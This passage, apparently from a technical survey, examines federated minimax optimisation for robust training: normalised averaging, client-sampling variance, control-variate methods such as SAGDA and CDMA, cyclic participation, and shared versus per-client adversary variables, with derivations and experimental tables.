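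If the server uses the intended weights, χ² and the shift are both zero and the bound reduces to 2ε_opt. For losses that are concave but not strongly concave, the corresponding bound depends on the difference between the minimisers that define the Moreau envelopes of the two value functions, which is also zero when the weights agree.

### What normalising costs in noise

Removing the bias makes the average gradient noisier. In the example, the clients compute seven gradients per round. Pooling all seven would give a variance of σ²/7, or 0.143σ², where σ² is the variance of one gradient. Averaging within each client first, and then across the two clients, gives 0.175σ², which is 1.225 times as large, because client 1's two gradients get half of the weight. For equally weighted clients this factor is exactly 1 + χ², so χ², which measured the bias under plain averaging, is also the relative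 increase in variance from removing that bias.

The convergence rate of Fed-Norm-SGDA contains the square root of this factor. Its client-drift term also depends on the square of the ratio between the largest τ_i and the average. This squared ratio is about 2 in the example, but a client that takes ten times the average number of steps raises it to 100. Capping the work of the busiest clients may therefore be worthwhile even with the correction in place.

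### The measured effect on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues tested Fed-Norm-SGDA+ on their shared-perturbation problem, training VGG11 on CIFAR-10 across 15 clients. They split the data very unevenly, using a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1. Each client made a random number of local passes, from 2 to 5 in one setting and from 2 to 7 in the other. Over 200 rounds, Fed-Norm-SGDA+ outperformed Local SGDA+ both with and without momentum. Fed-Norm-SGDA also beat Local SGDA on a second task, in which the adversary put more weight on the classes with the highest loss.

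These results support the correction, but the size of its benefit is hard to judge because Sharma and colleagues published only accuracy curves for this comparison, with no table. The training also departed from the theory, which requires a timescale ratio that grows with κ. The ascent step size was 0.02 and the descent step size 0.016, a ratio of only 1.25.

Earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect, though only for ordinary training and clean accuracy. They also trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, using 16 clients and 100 rounds. Each client made two passes over its local data, which took between 16 and 408 steps. Plain averaging would then give the largest client about 650 times the effective weight of the smallest, although it held only about 25 times as much data.

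| Local method | Passes per round | Plain averaging | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2 | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| SGD with momentum | 2 | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| SGD with a pull to the starting point | 2 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| SGD | 2 to 5, at random | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| SGD with momentum | 2 to 5, at random | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| SGD with a pull to the starting point | 2 to 5, at random | 63.7% | 73.4% |
| SGD with control variates | 2 to 5, at random | 74.7% | 74.7% |

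Normalising gained 5.6 to 9.7 points, except with control variates, where it made no difference. Control variates need twice the communication, but combining them with momentum and normalisation gave the best result in this comparison, 79.2%.

### Biases that normalising leaves in place

The derivation of the effective weights assumed small steps, and normalised averaging is less accurate with larger ones. In the two-client example, it settles at (1.00, −0.85) with step sizes of 0.1 and at (1.00, −0.985) with step sizes of 0.01. The error arises because the average of five gradients along a path differs more from the gradient at the start than the average of two does, so the clients' contributions don't cancel exactly. This error shrinks in proportion to the step size, whereas the error of plain averaging remains even with very small steps.

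Equal step counts do not remove every bias either, because client drift also shifts the solution when the clients' losses have different curvatures. Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, worked out how much of this is unavoidable when minimising quadratics with curvatures between μ and L. Local steps make the averaged update better conditioned, which speeds up convergence, but they also displace the point it converges to. If the condition number of the update is to be at most *q*, the smallest possible worst-case displacement is

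(L − μq) / (2μL√q)

times the root-mean-square client gradient at the true optimum. In the earlier drift example, with curvatures of 1 and 3, ten local steps lower the condition number from 3 to 1.49. The formula then gives 0.154, and the actual displacement was 0.151. Methods with control variates can escape this limit, since the theorem covers only clients that apply one fixed rule to their own gradients.

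Clients can also differ in how often their updates arrive. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao et al., 2025) shows that if client *i*'s upload fails with probability q_i, plain averaging gives it an effective weight proportional to p_i(1 − q_i)τ_i. Normalising removes τ_i from this weight but leaves 1 − q_i. The two biases can offset each other. If client 2 in the example lost 60% of its uploads, its five steps would count as two on average, and plain averaging would give the correct result. Normalising alone would move θ to 0.57. Weng and colleagues propose choosing clients with probabilities that compensate for both effects, and report accuracy gains of 4.3% to 36% over existing methods for minimisation.

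Adaptive step sizes also give clients unequal influence. Many optimisers shorten their steps as they accumulate large gradients, so a client with large gradients moves less and has less influence on the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Near-Optimal Convergence for Distributed Minimax Optimization with Adaptive Stepsizes*, studied this in networks without a server, where neighbours average with each other. They constructed a three-node minimax problem in which the method never moves from certain starting points, however large the gradient is there. To fix this, they had the nodes exchange two extra numbers, their accumulated squared gradients for θ and for δ, until their step sizes agree. With strong concavity in δ, the corrected method comes arbitrarily close to the 1/ε⁴ rate of a single machine.

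Normalising also needs at least one usable step from each client, so it doesn't help devices that are too small to run adversarial training.

### Can the server stop waiting?

Normalised averaging lets fast clients keep working during a round, but the server still waits for every participant to report. Asynchronous methods have no rounds. In the simplest version, which *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) calls naive asynchronous SGD, the server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. If the clients' data differ, this brings back the mismatch, because a client that is five times as fast supplies five times as many updates.

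Tyurin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult*, examines how much time a better method could save in minimisation. Let client *i* need s_i seconds per gradient. When the clients' data may differ arbitrarily, the best possible training time is of order

s_max LΔ/ε² + s̄ σ²LΔ/(nε⁴)

where s_max is the time of the slowest client, s̄ is the average, and Δ is the initial excess loss. The method that achieves this averages each client's gradients before combining them, as Fed-Norm-SGDA does. If all clients have the same data, the server can pool the gradients instead, and the time depends on the harmonic mean of the s_i, which one slow device barely affects. With nine devices that need one second and one that needs 100, the ordinary mean is 10.9 seconds and the harmonic mean is 1.1.

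Having similar data does not guarantee that clients come close to the faster rate. Tyurin proved this even for strongly convex quadratics whose gradients differ by an arbitrarily small fixed amount, when the required accuracy is high enough. In the construction, each client holds information about one coordinate of the solution that no other client has, so the others cannot make up for it by doing more work. Reaching the faster rate requires stronger assumptions, under which the clients' losses share a minimiser.

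Recent work on stragglers is mostly about minimisation. For example, *Clipping Makes Distributed and Federated Asynchronous SGD Robust to Stragglers* (2026) proposes limiting the length of gradients and does not treat a maximised variable. For minimax problems, Yashwanth and colleagues let each client keep its own δ_i, but their analysis has all clients take the same number of local steps. An asynchronous minimax method would also have to handle late gradients for θ that were computed using an outdated value of the maximised variable.

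## What does it cost to hear from only some clients in each round?

Normalised averaging gives every client its intended weight if all of them report. If the server draws only P of the n clients each round, the weights are right on average, but each round's update reflects only the clients drawn.

### The variance of a sampled average

Let g_i be the update that client *i* would send, ḡ the average over all n clients, and b_i = g_i − ḡ. Suppose that the clients have equal weights and the server draws P of them at random without replacement. It draws any given client with probability P/n, and any given pair with probability P(P − 1)/(n(n − 1)). The error of the sampled average is 1/P times the sum of the b_i it draws. The error is zero on average, and its expected squared length is

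(1/P²) [ (P/n) Σ ‖b_i‖² + P(P − 1)/(n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} b_i·b_j ]

The b_i add up to zero, so the products b_i·b_j over all pairs must add up to −Σ ‖b_i‖². If V is the average of ‖b_i‖² over the clients, the expression simplifies to

(n − P)/(n − 1) · V/P

Sampling with replacement would give V/P. Sampling without replacement multiplies this by an extra factor, which is 1 at P = 1 and 0 at P = n. The factor is 0.36 when 10 of 15 clients take part and 0.999 when 1,000 of a million phones do, so n has almost no effect when it is much larger than P.

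*On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to whole rounds of local training. Its proof defines the local steps that absent clients would have taken, so that all n clients have an update and the server's draw is a sample from those n updates.

### Why local steps do not average this error away

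A client's update adds up τ gradients. The mini-batch errors in those gradients are independent, so the squared length of their sum grows in proportion to τ. The difference between this client's data and everyone else's affects every step, so its squared contribution grows as τ².

The average loss of the two quadratic clients in the drift example is lowest at θ = 0.75. If the server draws one of them at random in each round, and that client takes one local step of size 0.1, θ keeps jumping around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Ten local steps of the same size raise the standard deviation to 0.40. With ten steps of size 0.01, it is 0.12, so the size of the jumps depends mainly on the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

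### The three-part bound

For equally weighted clients that each take τ steps, Sharma and colleagues bound the smallest expected squared gradient of Φ over T rounds by order

κ² [ (1 + σ_L²)/√(PτT) + (σ_L² + τσ_G²)/(τT) + (n − P)/(n − 1) · σ_G² √(τ/(PT)) ]

This holds under strong concavity or the PL condition, with β_L = 0 for simplicity. The first part is the error of SGDA with an exchange after every step, the second comes from local steps, and the third comes from sampling clients.

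The second part shrinks as 1/T and soon becomes negligible. The first and third both shrink as 1/√T, but more local steps reduce the first and increase the third. For example, if n = 15, P = 5, T = 1,000 and σ_L = σ_G = 1, and we ignore κ² and other constants, the three parts are 0.009, 0.001 and 0.032 with τ = 10, and 0.004, 0.001 and 0.064 with τ = 40. Halving P from 10 to 5 multiplies the third part by about 2.8, because (n − P)/(n − 1) doubles and 1/√P grows by a factor of √2.

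To reach ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ ε, the third part must fall to about ε², which takes

T = κ⁴σ_G⁴ ((n − P)/(n − 1))² τ/(Pε⁴)

rounds. Full participation needs only κ²/ε². With κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and P = 5, and without the constants, that is 20 million rounds at τ = 1 and 200 million at τ = 10, compared with 10,000 under full participation. If the clients' data do not differ (σ_G = 0), the third part disappears and κ²/ε² rounds are again enough.

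### Is the growth with τ real?

The growth comes from the choice of step size. Let *u* be the total descent step in a round, which is the client step size times τ times the server step size. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *SAGDA*, give a bound for plain averaging before any step size has been chosen. Without κ, the drift term and constants, it has the form

1/(uT) + uσ_L²/(Pτ) + u(1 − P/n)σ_G²/P

Setting u = √(Pτ/T) balances the first two terms and turns the third into the term that grows with τ in Sharma and colleagues' result. With this choice, the model moves further in each round as τ rises, though each round still uses updates from only P clients. Setting u = √(P/T) instead makes the first and third terms of order 1/√(PT) for any τ, and the noise term is smaller. The number of rounds is then of order κ⁴/(Pε⁴), also for any τ. Yang and colleagues state the 1/√(PT) rate for plain averaging.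 *CDMA*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, obtains a rate of κ²/T^{2/3} + κ²/√(PT), which also does not grow with τ.

For minimisation, Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Their leading sampling term is of order √((n − P)/((n − 1)PT)), and they trace the extra √τ in an earlier bound to the step size used there. Their analysis is new in how little it assumes about the clients. Sharma and colleagues require constants β_G and σ_G that limit the clients' gradients at every point. Wang and colleagues construct two smooth losses, both bounded below, for which no such constants exist, because the slope of the average loss stays below 1 while the difference between the clients' slopes grows without limit.

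They replace σ_G with the gap between the lowest average loss and the average of the clients' own lowest losses. This gap is finite whenever every loss is bounded below, and it is 0.19 for the two quadratics. If the losses are L-smooth, the average squared difference between the clients' gradients and the mean gradient is at most 2L times the sum of this gap and the current excess loss. They also let the gradient noise grow with a client's excess loss, whereas Sharma and colleagues let it grow with the squared gradient, a more restrictive assumption for smooth losses.

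Yang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues avoid the growth while still assuming bounded differences between clients, so these weaker assumptions are not what removes it. The proof does not carry over directly to minimax problems, because it measures progress against each client's lowest loss and has no counterpart for a variable that raises the loss.

Wang and colleagues also ran a numerical test with 40 clients and one-dimensional losses, raising τ from 3 to 200 while keeping the product of the step size and τ fixed. The gap between sampling four clients and using all 40, scaled as the theory prescribes, did not follow a √τ trend. This supports their bound, but because the test held that product fixed, it does not cover training that keeps the client step size fixed as τ rises, where the two-client example does show growth.

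With well-chosen steps, then, local work does not worsen the leading term, but it does not improve it either once sampling error dominates. Experiments are more favourable to local steps. Xie and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and compared methods after equal amounts of uploaded data. Plain averaging with local steps reached a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) of 44.7, compared with 222.7 for one step per exchange. The worst-case theory does not explain a gap of that size.

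### The participation experiment on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also varied participation in their shared-perturbation task on CIFAR-10. They compared P = 5, 10 and 15 participating clients out of 15, with Dirichlet parameters α = 0.1 and α = 1.0, and each client made two to five local passes per round. Robust test accuracy was lower with fewer participants and with the more skewed data (α = 0.1). The paper reports these results only as curves, so they confirm the direction of the effect but don't give its size.

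Nor do they test the factor of 2.8. The experiment used Fed-Norm-SGDA+, the version for losses that are concave but not strongly concave. The sampling term in its bound is of order

[ (n − P)/((n − 1)PT) ]^{1/4}

which contains no τ and grows by a factor of only 1.4 between P = 10 and P = 5. It still makes partial participation expensive, as it raises the number of rounds from 1/ε⁴ to 1/(Pε⁸).

### SAGDA's control variates

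Drawing more clients reduces the sampling error but needs more communication. The alternative is to make each client's update look more like the average of all clients' updates. SAGDA does this with control variates, for θ and δ alike. Each client *i* has a reference gradient v_i, the server has an average v̄, and every local step uses

∇f_i(θ_i, δ_i; ξ) − v_i + v̄

If the local variables have not moved far, the first two terms nearly cancel and the client follows v̄. Yang and colleagues offer two ways to obtain the references:

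- **Stored references.** Each client keeps its v_i from the last round in which it took part. When it returns, it computes a new one and sends the change, and the server adds 1/n of that change to v̄.
- **Fresh references.** At the start of a round, the P chosen clients send a gradient at the current θ and δ. The server averages these P gradients to get v̄ and sends it back before local training begins.

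For both versions, Yang and colleagues prove a convergence rate of 1/√(PτT) under the PL condition, without bounding how much the clients' data differ. This rate requires on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/(Pε⁴) gradients per client, so local steps become useful again.

The result for fresh references cannot be right in general. If P = 1, then v̄ and v_i are the same gradient, so the correction is zero and the method is plain averaging. On the two quadratic clients, plain averaging keeps jumping even with exact gradients. Adding −δ²/2 to both losses turns this example into a minimax problem that meets the theorem's assumptions. With exact gradients and a fixed small step size, the stated bound then falls to zero as T grows, even though the method keeps jumping. Fresh references can correct only for differences among the chosen clients, because they contain no information about the absent ones.

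Stored references do contain that information, so in the two-client example they can hold θ at the optimum even if only one client takes part. But clients must then keep data between rounds, and a phone that takes part once a month will return with an old reference. The theorem also limits *u* to order (P/n)², so its 1/ε² bound on rounds leaves out a factor of (n/P)². With 1,000 clients and ten per round, that factor is 10,000.

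Some of this increase may come from the proof. For a similar method with control variates, *Anchor Sampling for Federated Learning with Partial Client Participation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists a factor of only (n/P)^{2/3} in a table of results for minimisation, or about 22 in the same example. The experiments in *SAGDA* don't settle the question, because although SAGDA needed fewer rounds than its competitors on logistic regression and AUC maximisation, all 100 clients apparently took part.

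### CDMA and the first clients to respond

CDMA is meant for large numbers of unreliable phones, so it needs neither stored references nor a reply from every client that the server contacts. One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current and previous values of θ and δ to a random group of clients, larger than it needs, and uses the first P replies.
2. Each of these clients computes its full local gradient at both points. Writing *x* for θ and δ together, the server updates a running estimate of the average gradient:

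   c_t = (1 − ω)c_{t−1} + (1/P) Σ [ ∇f_i(x_t) − (1 − ω)∇f_i(x_{t−1}) ]

3. The server sends c_t and x_t to a second random group. Each client takes τ descent ascent steps with the corrected gradient ∇f_i(x_i; ξ) − ∇f_i(x_t; ξ) + c_t.
4. The server averages the first P local models to arrive.

When ω = 1, the estimate c_t is the average gradient of the first P clients. This version, CDMA-ONE, reduces client drift but not the sampling error, and needs κ²/ε² + κ⁴/(Pε⁴) rounds. It is very close to SAGDA with fresh references, but its bound retains the sampling term.

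A small ω makes the estimate rely mostly on changes in the gradient, as in FedSGDA-M. On the two quadratic clients, the gradients at θ = 0.75 differ by 1.5. If θ moves by 0.01, one gradient changes by 0.01 and the other by 0.03, so the server's choice of client matters much less. This version, CDMA-ADA, needs about κ²/ε² + κ³/(√P ε³) rounds. With κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and P = 5, and again ignoring constants, that is about 460,000 rounds, compared with 20 million for CDMA-ONE. If the clients' second derivatives are also nearly equal, the bound falls further as τ grows, to about κ/ε² + κ²/(√P ε³) once τ reaches κ.

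| Method | Communication rounds under partial participation |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, steps of Sharma and colleagues | κ⁴τ/(Pε⁴) |
| Plain averaging, steps of Xie and colleagues | κ³/ε³ + κ⁴/(Pε⁴) |
| CDMA-ONE | κ²/ε² + κ⁴/(Pε⁴) |
| CDMA-ADA | κ²/ε² + κ³/(√P ε³) |
| SAGDA, stored references | 1/ε², with the dependence on κ and n/P omitted |

All the rates in the table assume the PL condition in δ, and the first is for small ε. The theory of CDMA also assumes that δ is unconstrained, so it does not cover a perturbation confined to a ball. Xie and colleagues further assume that the first clients to reply are typical of all clients, which may not hold in practice. If owners of new phones have different data from owners of old ones, using the first P replies gives the newer, faster phones too much weight, and a better gradient estimate does not correct this.

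Xie and colleagues tested robust training on handwritten digits and FashionMNIST. They spread the data over 500 clients so that each held a single class, and let between half and all of the contacted clients respond. Methods that upload gradients as well as models contacted eight clients per round, and the others contacted 16, so that all methods uploaded the same amount of data. CDMA-ADA had the lowest loss on perturbed images, and CDMA-ONE also beat plain averaging. The corrections therefore helped more than contacting twice as many clients.

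### Keeping the last update of every client

The server can also do the remembering. Howlader, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *FEDADAVR*, call client-sampling variance the dominant error of federated averaging when few clients take part and their data differ. In their method, the server stores the latest update y_i from every client. When P clients send new updates g_i, it uses

(1/P) Σ (g_i − y_i) + (1/n) Σ y_j

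where the first sum covers the clients in this round and the second covers all n. Only the difference between a client's new and old updates then contributes to the sampling error. An adaptive optimiser on the server sets a separate step size for each parameter, because clients with rare classes update some parameters only occasionally.

Clients do no extra work, but the server has to store n vectors the size of the model. Storing each number in four bits cuts this memory by 87.5%, which makes the method feasible for hundreds of hospitals but hardly for millions of phones. The proof covers only minimisation, with full-precision storage and one of the optimisers. In a minimax problem, if a client keeps its own adversary variable, that variable can also become out of date while the client is absent.

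### Clients that take part on a schedule

All of these results assume that clients are drawn at random, but real availability follows patterns, such as the times when phones charge or hospitals do maintenance. Vangapally, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation*, study J groups of clients that take turns in a fixed order. AUC maximisation can be written as a minimax problem that maximises over a single number, and the loss is strongly concave in that number.

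A fixed order makes every round biased, because the expected update follows the gradient of the active group rather than that of all clients. Each group contributes once over a full cycle, so Vangapally and colleagues compare all the updates in a cycle with the gradients at the start of the cycle. If the steps are small, the model barely changes during the cycle and the groups' biases nearly cancel.

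A schedule can even be better than choosing clients at random. If the two quadratic clients take turns with single steps of 0.1, θ alternates between 0.73 and 0.81. With steps of 0.01 it alternates between 0.748 and 0.756, so the error shrinks tenfold. With random draws, the same reduction in step size lowers the standard deviation only about threefold, from 0.13 to 0.04.

The method of Vangapally and colleagues runs in stages, each of which adds a quadratic pull towards the previous stage's result and uses smaller step sizes. It takes about J/(μ^{3/2}√ε) rounds to bring Φ within ε of its minimum, where μ is the constant in a PL condition on Φ. Apart from the factor J, this matches the best rate they cite for full participation. The rate can't be compared with those in the table, because ε now measures a gap in loss instead of a gradient, and the PL condition concerns θ instead of δ. The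 number of local steps must also shrink in proportion to 1/J, because a longer cycle leaves more time for drift.

In their experiments, the scheduled method usually did better than a comparable one with random draws. The figures are test AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Clients | Random draws | Fixed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.939 | 0.932 |
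| Chest X-rays | 100 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| Insurance fraud | 50 | 0.742 | 0.762 |

The insurance data divide naturally into one client for each US state. These networks learned to rank examples under class imbalance, with no attacker, so the results are weak evidence about robust accuracy.

### Clients that follow no schedule

Under cyclic participation, every group returns after J rounds. If availability is arbitrary, there must be some other guarantee that clients return. A server that never receives anything from the second quadratic client cannot determine whether the best θ is 0.75 or some other value.

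Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of minimisation that handles arbitrary participation patterns, though its method requires clients to keep extra variables between rounds. Sharma and colleagues left minimax training with unpredictable client participation to future work. Vangapally and colleagues' analysis of cyclic participation covers part of that problem, but it depends on every group contributing equally in each cycle.

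## Should clients share one perturbation or keep their own?

Local SGDA and most of its successors average δ across clients, just as they average θ. In October 2026 Yashwanth and colleagues objected that in adversarial training each client perturbs its own inputs, so averaging the perturbations does not solve the robust training problem.

### Why averaging can cancel the attack

Mismatched sizes are one obstacle to averaging perturbations, but averaging can fail even when the sizes match. If one client holds an example and another holds its mirror image, the worst perturbations for the linear classifier from earlier are (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25). Their average is zero, so a server that averaged them would send back no attack.

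If each client keeps its own δ_i, the value function becomes

Φ(θ) = Σ p_i max f_i(θ, δ_i) = Σ p_i Φ_i(θ)

where each maximum runs over client *i*'s own allowed set. Since δ_i appears only in f_i, every client can maximise alone. When the worst perturbations are unique, Danskin's theorem gives ∇Φ as the weighted average of the clients' gradients at those perturbations. The clients therefore only need to send θ, and the size of the message does not depend on the size of the adversary variable.

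### When a shared adversary is the right model

Separate perturbations suit an attacker who can tailor the attack to each input or client. A shared δ is correct for threats that can't be tailored. For example, a universal perturbation is the same for every image, and a change in the weather may affect all the cameras in a region alike. Training against separate perturbations in these cases would prepare the network for attacks that cannot occur, and would probably reduce its clean accuracy.

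Sharing also has practical advantages. Averaging *n* independent ascent steps divides the variance of their noise by *n*. A client with few examples benefits from a perturbation fitted to all clients' data, and a client that missed several rounds receives an up-to-date δ along with θ.

Separate variables still keep some of the noise reduction. In the earlier examples where the gradient with respect to θ is θ + δ, the server's average depends on the δ_i only through their mean, so independent errors in them largely cancel. Only errors that enter θ's gradient nonlinearly remain after averaging.

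### Affine shifts on each client

Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, had already kept the adversary on the client, for a different threat. Two phones may photograph the same scene with different brightness, contrast and blur, and each phone distorts all its pictures in the same way. They model this as an affine shift, which replaces every input *a* on client *i* by

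Λ_i a + δ_i

where Λ_i is a matrix close to the identity. The adversary chooses Λ_i and δ_i to raise the client's average loss, less a penalty proportional to ‖Λ_i − I‖² + ‖δ_i‖². The change to an image depends on the image through Λ_i, so this adversary is more flexible than a single δ_i for the whole client and less flexible than one δ_j per image. For CIFAR-10 the matrix has about 9.4 million entries, a good reason not to send it.

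FedRobust, the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues, alternates ascent steps on (Λ_i, δ_i) with descent steps on θ_i, and the server averages only the θ_i. They point out that the clients' adversaries still influence one another, because each one changes the averaged model that the others attack next.

The researchers tested FedRobust on CIFAR-10 with ten clients of 5,000 images each. Under adversarial affine shifts, it beat federated averaging by as much as 54%, and in most of the experiments it also beat PGD training. Against ordinary ℓ2 perturbations, it matched PGD training in almost all cases and trained four times as fast. This speedup is about what one would expect, since FedRobust took two ascent steps per descent step and PGD took ten. The robustness results are harder to compare because they set the strength of the two training adversaries by different rules.

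### Worst-case weights over clients

An adversary can also choose which clients count. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, replace the fixed weights p_i by worst-case weights q_i:

min_θ max_q Σ q_i f_i(θ), with q_i ≥ 0 and Σ q_i = 1

The vector *q* has one entry per client, and the server holds it, so this adversary variable is shared by its nature.

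The two quadratic clients from the drift example, with losses θ²/2 and 3(θ − 1)²/2, show the effect. Minimising their average loss gives θ = 0.75, where the losses are 0.281 and 0.094. Using worst-case weights gives θ = 0.634, where both losses are 0.201. The worse-off client's loss falls from 0.281 to 0.201, while the average rises from 0.188 to 0.201.

DRFA works when only some clients take part in each round. The server draws clients with probabilities *q* and averages their models equally, so a client with a larger weight influences the model by being drawn more often. Updating *q* is harder, because the losses change during the local steps while *q* stays fixed on the server. DRFA picks one local step of the round at random, averages the clients' models from that step, and sends the averaged model to a second group of *P* clients drawn uniformly. Their losses on this model, multiplied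 by τn/P, give an unbiased estimate of the sum of the ascent directions for *q* over the whole round. The variance of this estimate grows as τ², and each round needs two exchanges between the server and clients.

For losses that are nonconvex in θ, Deng and colleagues prove that the squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope falls as K^{−1/8} over K local steps, with K^{3/4} communication rounds. Reaching a gradient norm of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε¹⁶ steps and 1/ε¹² rounds, far more than later methods for concave problems need under full participation. DRFA's experimental results were more encouraging. With ten clients that each held one class of FashionMNIST, DRFA reached 50% accuracy on the worst client with less communication than two methods designed to protect the worst-off clients, while plain averaging had not reached it after 300 rounds. DRFA's average accuracy was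 as good as that of plain averaging.

Two later methods build on DRFA. Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, 2025) add a correction to each client's loss to counter drift. They improve worst-client accuracy with fewer rounds, but their proof covers only convex losses. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, November 2026) combine worst-case weights with an adversary on each client that can shift the client's data distribution by a limited distance. Their method allows partial participation, and they tested it on predicting market demand.

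### Projected ascent with a private δ

Yashwanth and colleagues treat general losses and project each δ_i back into its own allowed set. A round works like one of Local SGDA, except that client *i* starts from the δ_i it kept from the previous round and projects after each ascent step:

δ_i ← Proj_i[ δ_i + ρη ∇_δ f_i(θ_i, δ_i) ]

At the end of the round, the client sends only θ_i to the server for averaging.

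For losses that are concave in δ_i, they prove that 1/ε⁸ gradients per client and 1/ε⁴ rounds are enough. The same number of rounds was hard to justify for Local SGDA+ with server step sizes, because its bound left out the progress that clients' local ascent steps make between averages. Here the bound includes all of that progress, since no server averages δ_i. A client can take order 1/ε⁴ ascent steps in a round and come close to its worst perturbation, while θ moves only by order ε². The printed bound omits a factor of τ in the term for θ's movement, but restoring it leaves the term at order ε² with the chosen step sizes. In the bounds for a shared δ, the number of gradients per client falls as *n* grows, but here it does not.

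Under a PL condition adapted to projected steps, the result is weaker. After K local steps, the average squared gradient of Φ is at most of order

1/√K + κ²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the gradient with respect to δ_i. The second term, the noise floor, depends on neither K nor the step sizes. Its constant in the theorem is 96, so with κ = 10 and σ = 0.1 the floor is also 96, which says almost nothing about how well the method works.

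The floor comes from the proof's bound on A, the average amount by which a client's current loss falls short of its worst-case loss. With θ held still, each step gives

A ← (1 − μρη/2)A + 3ρησ²

A settles at 6σ²/μ. The ascent step size ρη cancels because it multiplies both the shrinkage and the noise.

### How variance reduction removes the floor

The variance-reduced version, VR-SGDA, replaces σ² with something that shrinks. At the start of each round, client *i* stores a snapshot (θ̄, δ̄_i) and computes the exact gradient with respect to δ at that point, using all its data. Each ascent step then uses

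∇_δ f_i(θ_i, δ_i; ξ) − ∇_δ f_i(θ̄, δ̄_i; ξ) + ∇_δ f_i(θ̄, δ̄_i)

with the same sample ξ in the first two terms, whose sampling errors nearly cancel close to the snapshot, as in FedSGDA-M. If the loss is smooth for every individual sample, the variance is at most a multiple of the squared distance from the snapshot. Smaller steps keep the client closer to the snapshot, so the noise now falls with the step sizes and the floor disappears. The method needs 1/ε⁴ gradients per client and 1/ε³ rounds.

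Yashwanth and colleagues put the overhead at one extra gradient per local step plus some storage. Their algorithm also recomputes the exact gradient every round. For a client with 5,000 images and mini-batches of 50, this takes as much computation as 100 mini-batch gradients, which would be most of the computation in a round of ten local steps.

### Does the floor belong to the method or to the proof?

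Yashwanth and colleagues call the floor a limitation of the algorithm and attribute it to keeping δ_i private. But their theorem only bounds the error from above, so it cannot show that the error stays that large.

A one-dimensional case suggests that it doesn't. Let the loss be −(δ − c)²/2, with *c* inside the allowed interval, and let the gradient noise have variance 1. Without projection, the average shortfall is 0.026 with ascent steps of size 0.1 and 0.0025 with steps of size 0.01. Projection can only bring δ closer to *c*. The recursion above gives a bound of 6 for both step sizes.

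The proof loses precision where it multiplies the noise by the client's step. It bounds this product as if the noise always pointed in the most harmful direction, although the noise is zero on average. The same paper's proof for concave losses uses the zero average, and its noise term, (ρη)²σ², goes to zero with the step size. Reisizadeh and colleagues also keep the adversary on the client, and they assume the PL condition without projection. Their corresponding term is of order ρ²ηLσ², which also goes to zero, so keeping δ_i private cannot be the cause of the lost precision.

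Projection could still be the cause of the constant error floor, but a different argument removes the floor there too. It tracks the Moreau envelope of the client's negative loss over its allowed set instead of the shortfall itself. For a fixed θ, each step then adds noise of order L(ρη)²σ², while the projected PL condition shrinks the envelope's excess by a fraction of order μρη. The excess settles at order ρηκσ², which goes to zero with the step size. Slow movement of θ adds other errors, but smaller steps reduce those too, so the floor seems to result from the method of proof.

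The synthetic experiment does not contradict this. Ten clients each had a three-dimensional δ_i, with entries between −0.25 and 0.25, and a loss built from a nonconcave function that satisfies the PL condition. Plain SGDA levelled off, and VR-SGDA reached a squared gradient about a hundred times smaller. But any constant step size produces such a plateau. Showing that the floor is independent of the step size would require reducing the step size and finding the plateau unchanged, and the paper describes no such test.

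The small interval also undermines the test. The paper's check of the PL condition requires the best δ_i to lie inside the interval. The argument of the function then never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. The loss is strongly concave in that range, and noise is known to shrink with the step size when the loss is strongly concave. The simulated noise also favoured VR-SGDA, because most of it did not depend on θ or δ_i, and that part cancelled exactly between the two sampled gradients. Variance reduction can still be worth using, since it lowers the error at a given step size.

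### What the experiments compare

Yashwanth and colleagues compared shared and separate adversaries on two real datasets, with ten clients in each. In one of them, Banking-77, the task is to recognise what a bank customer wants from the question they ask. The researchers kept the 20 most frequent categories, divided the data among clients with a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1, and trained the language model BERT for 100 rounds. The adversary was a small network that turns random noise into perturbations of BERT's word representations. In the shared version the server averaged the clients' adversary networks, and in the separate version each client kept its own.

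The other task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. The colour matched the class in 80% of the training images, so a network could rely on colour instead of shape. It matched in only half of the test images. Here the adversary reweighted the four combinations of colour and class.

| Adversary | Banking-77, worst client | Banking-77, mean | Coloured digits, worst group | Coloured digits, mean |
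|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| Shared | 34.1% | 55.6% | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| One per client | 38.2% | 54.5% | 72.4% | 75.6% |

On Banking-77, separate generators raised the worst client's accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. The worst client's gain is about twice the reported variation between runs. All the Banking-77 figures are clean accuracies, so they show how evenly the model serves its clients but do not measure robustness to attack. The experiment also does not test the argument about mismatched sizes, because every client's generator has the same shape and the generators could be averaged.

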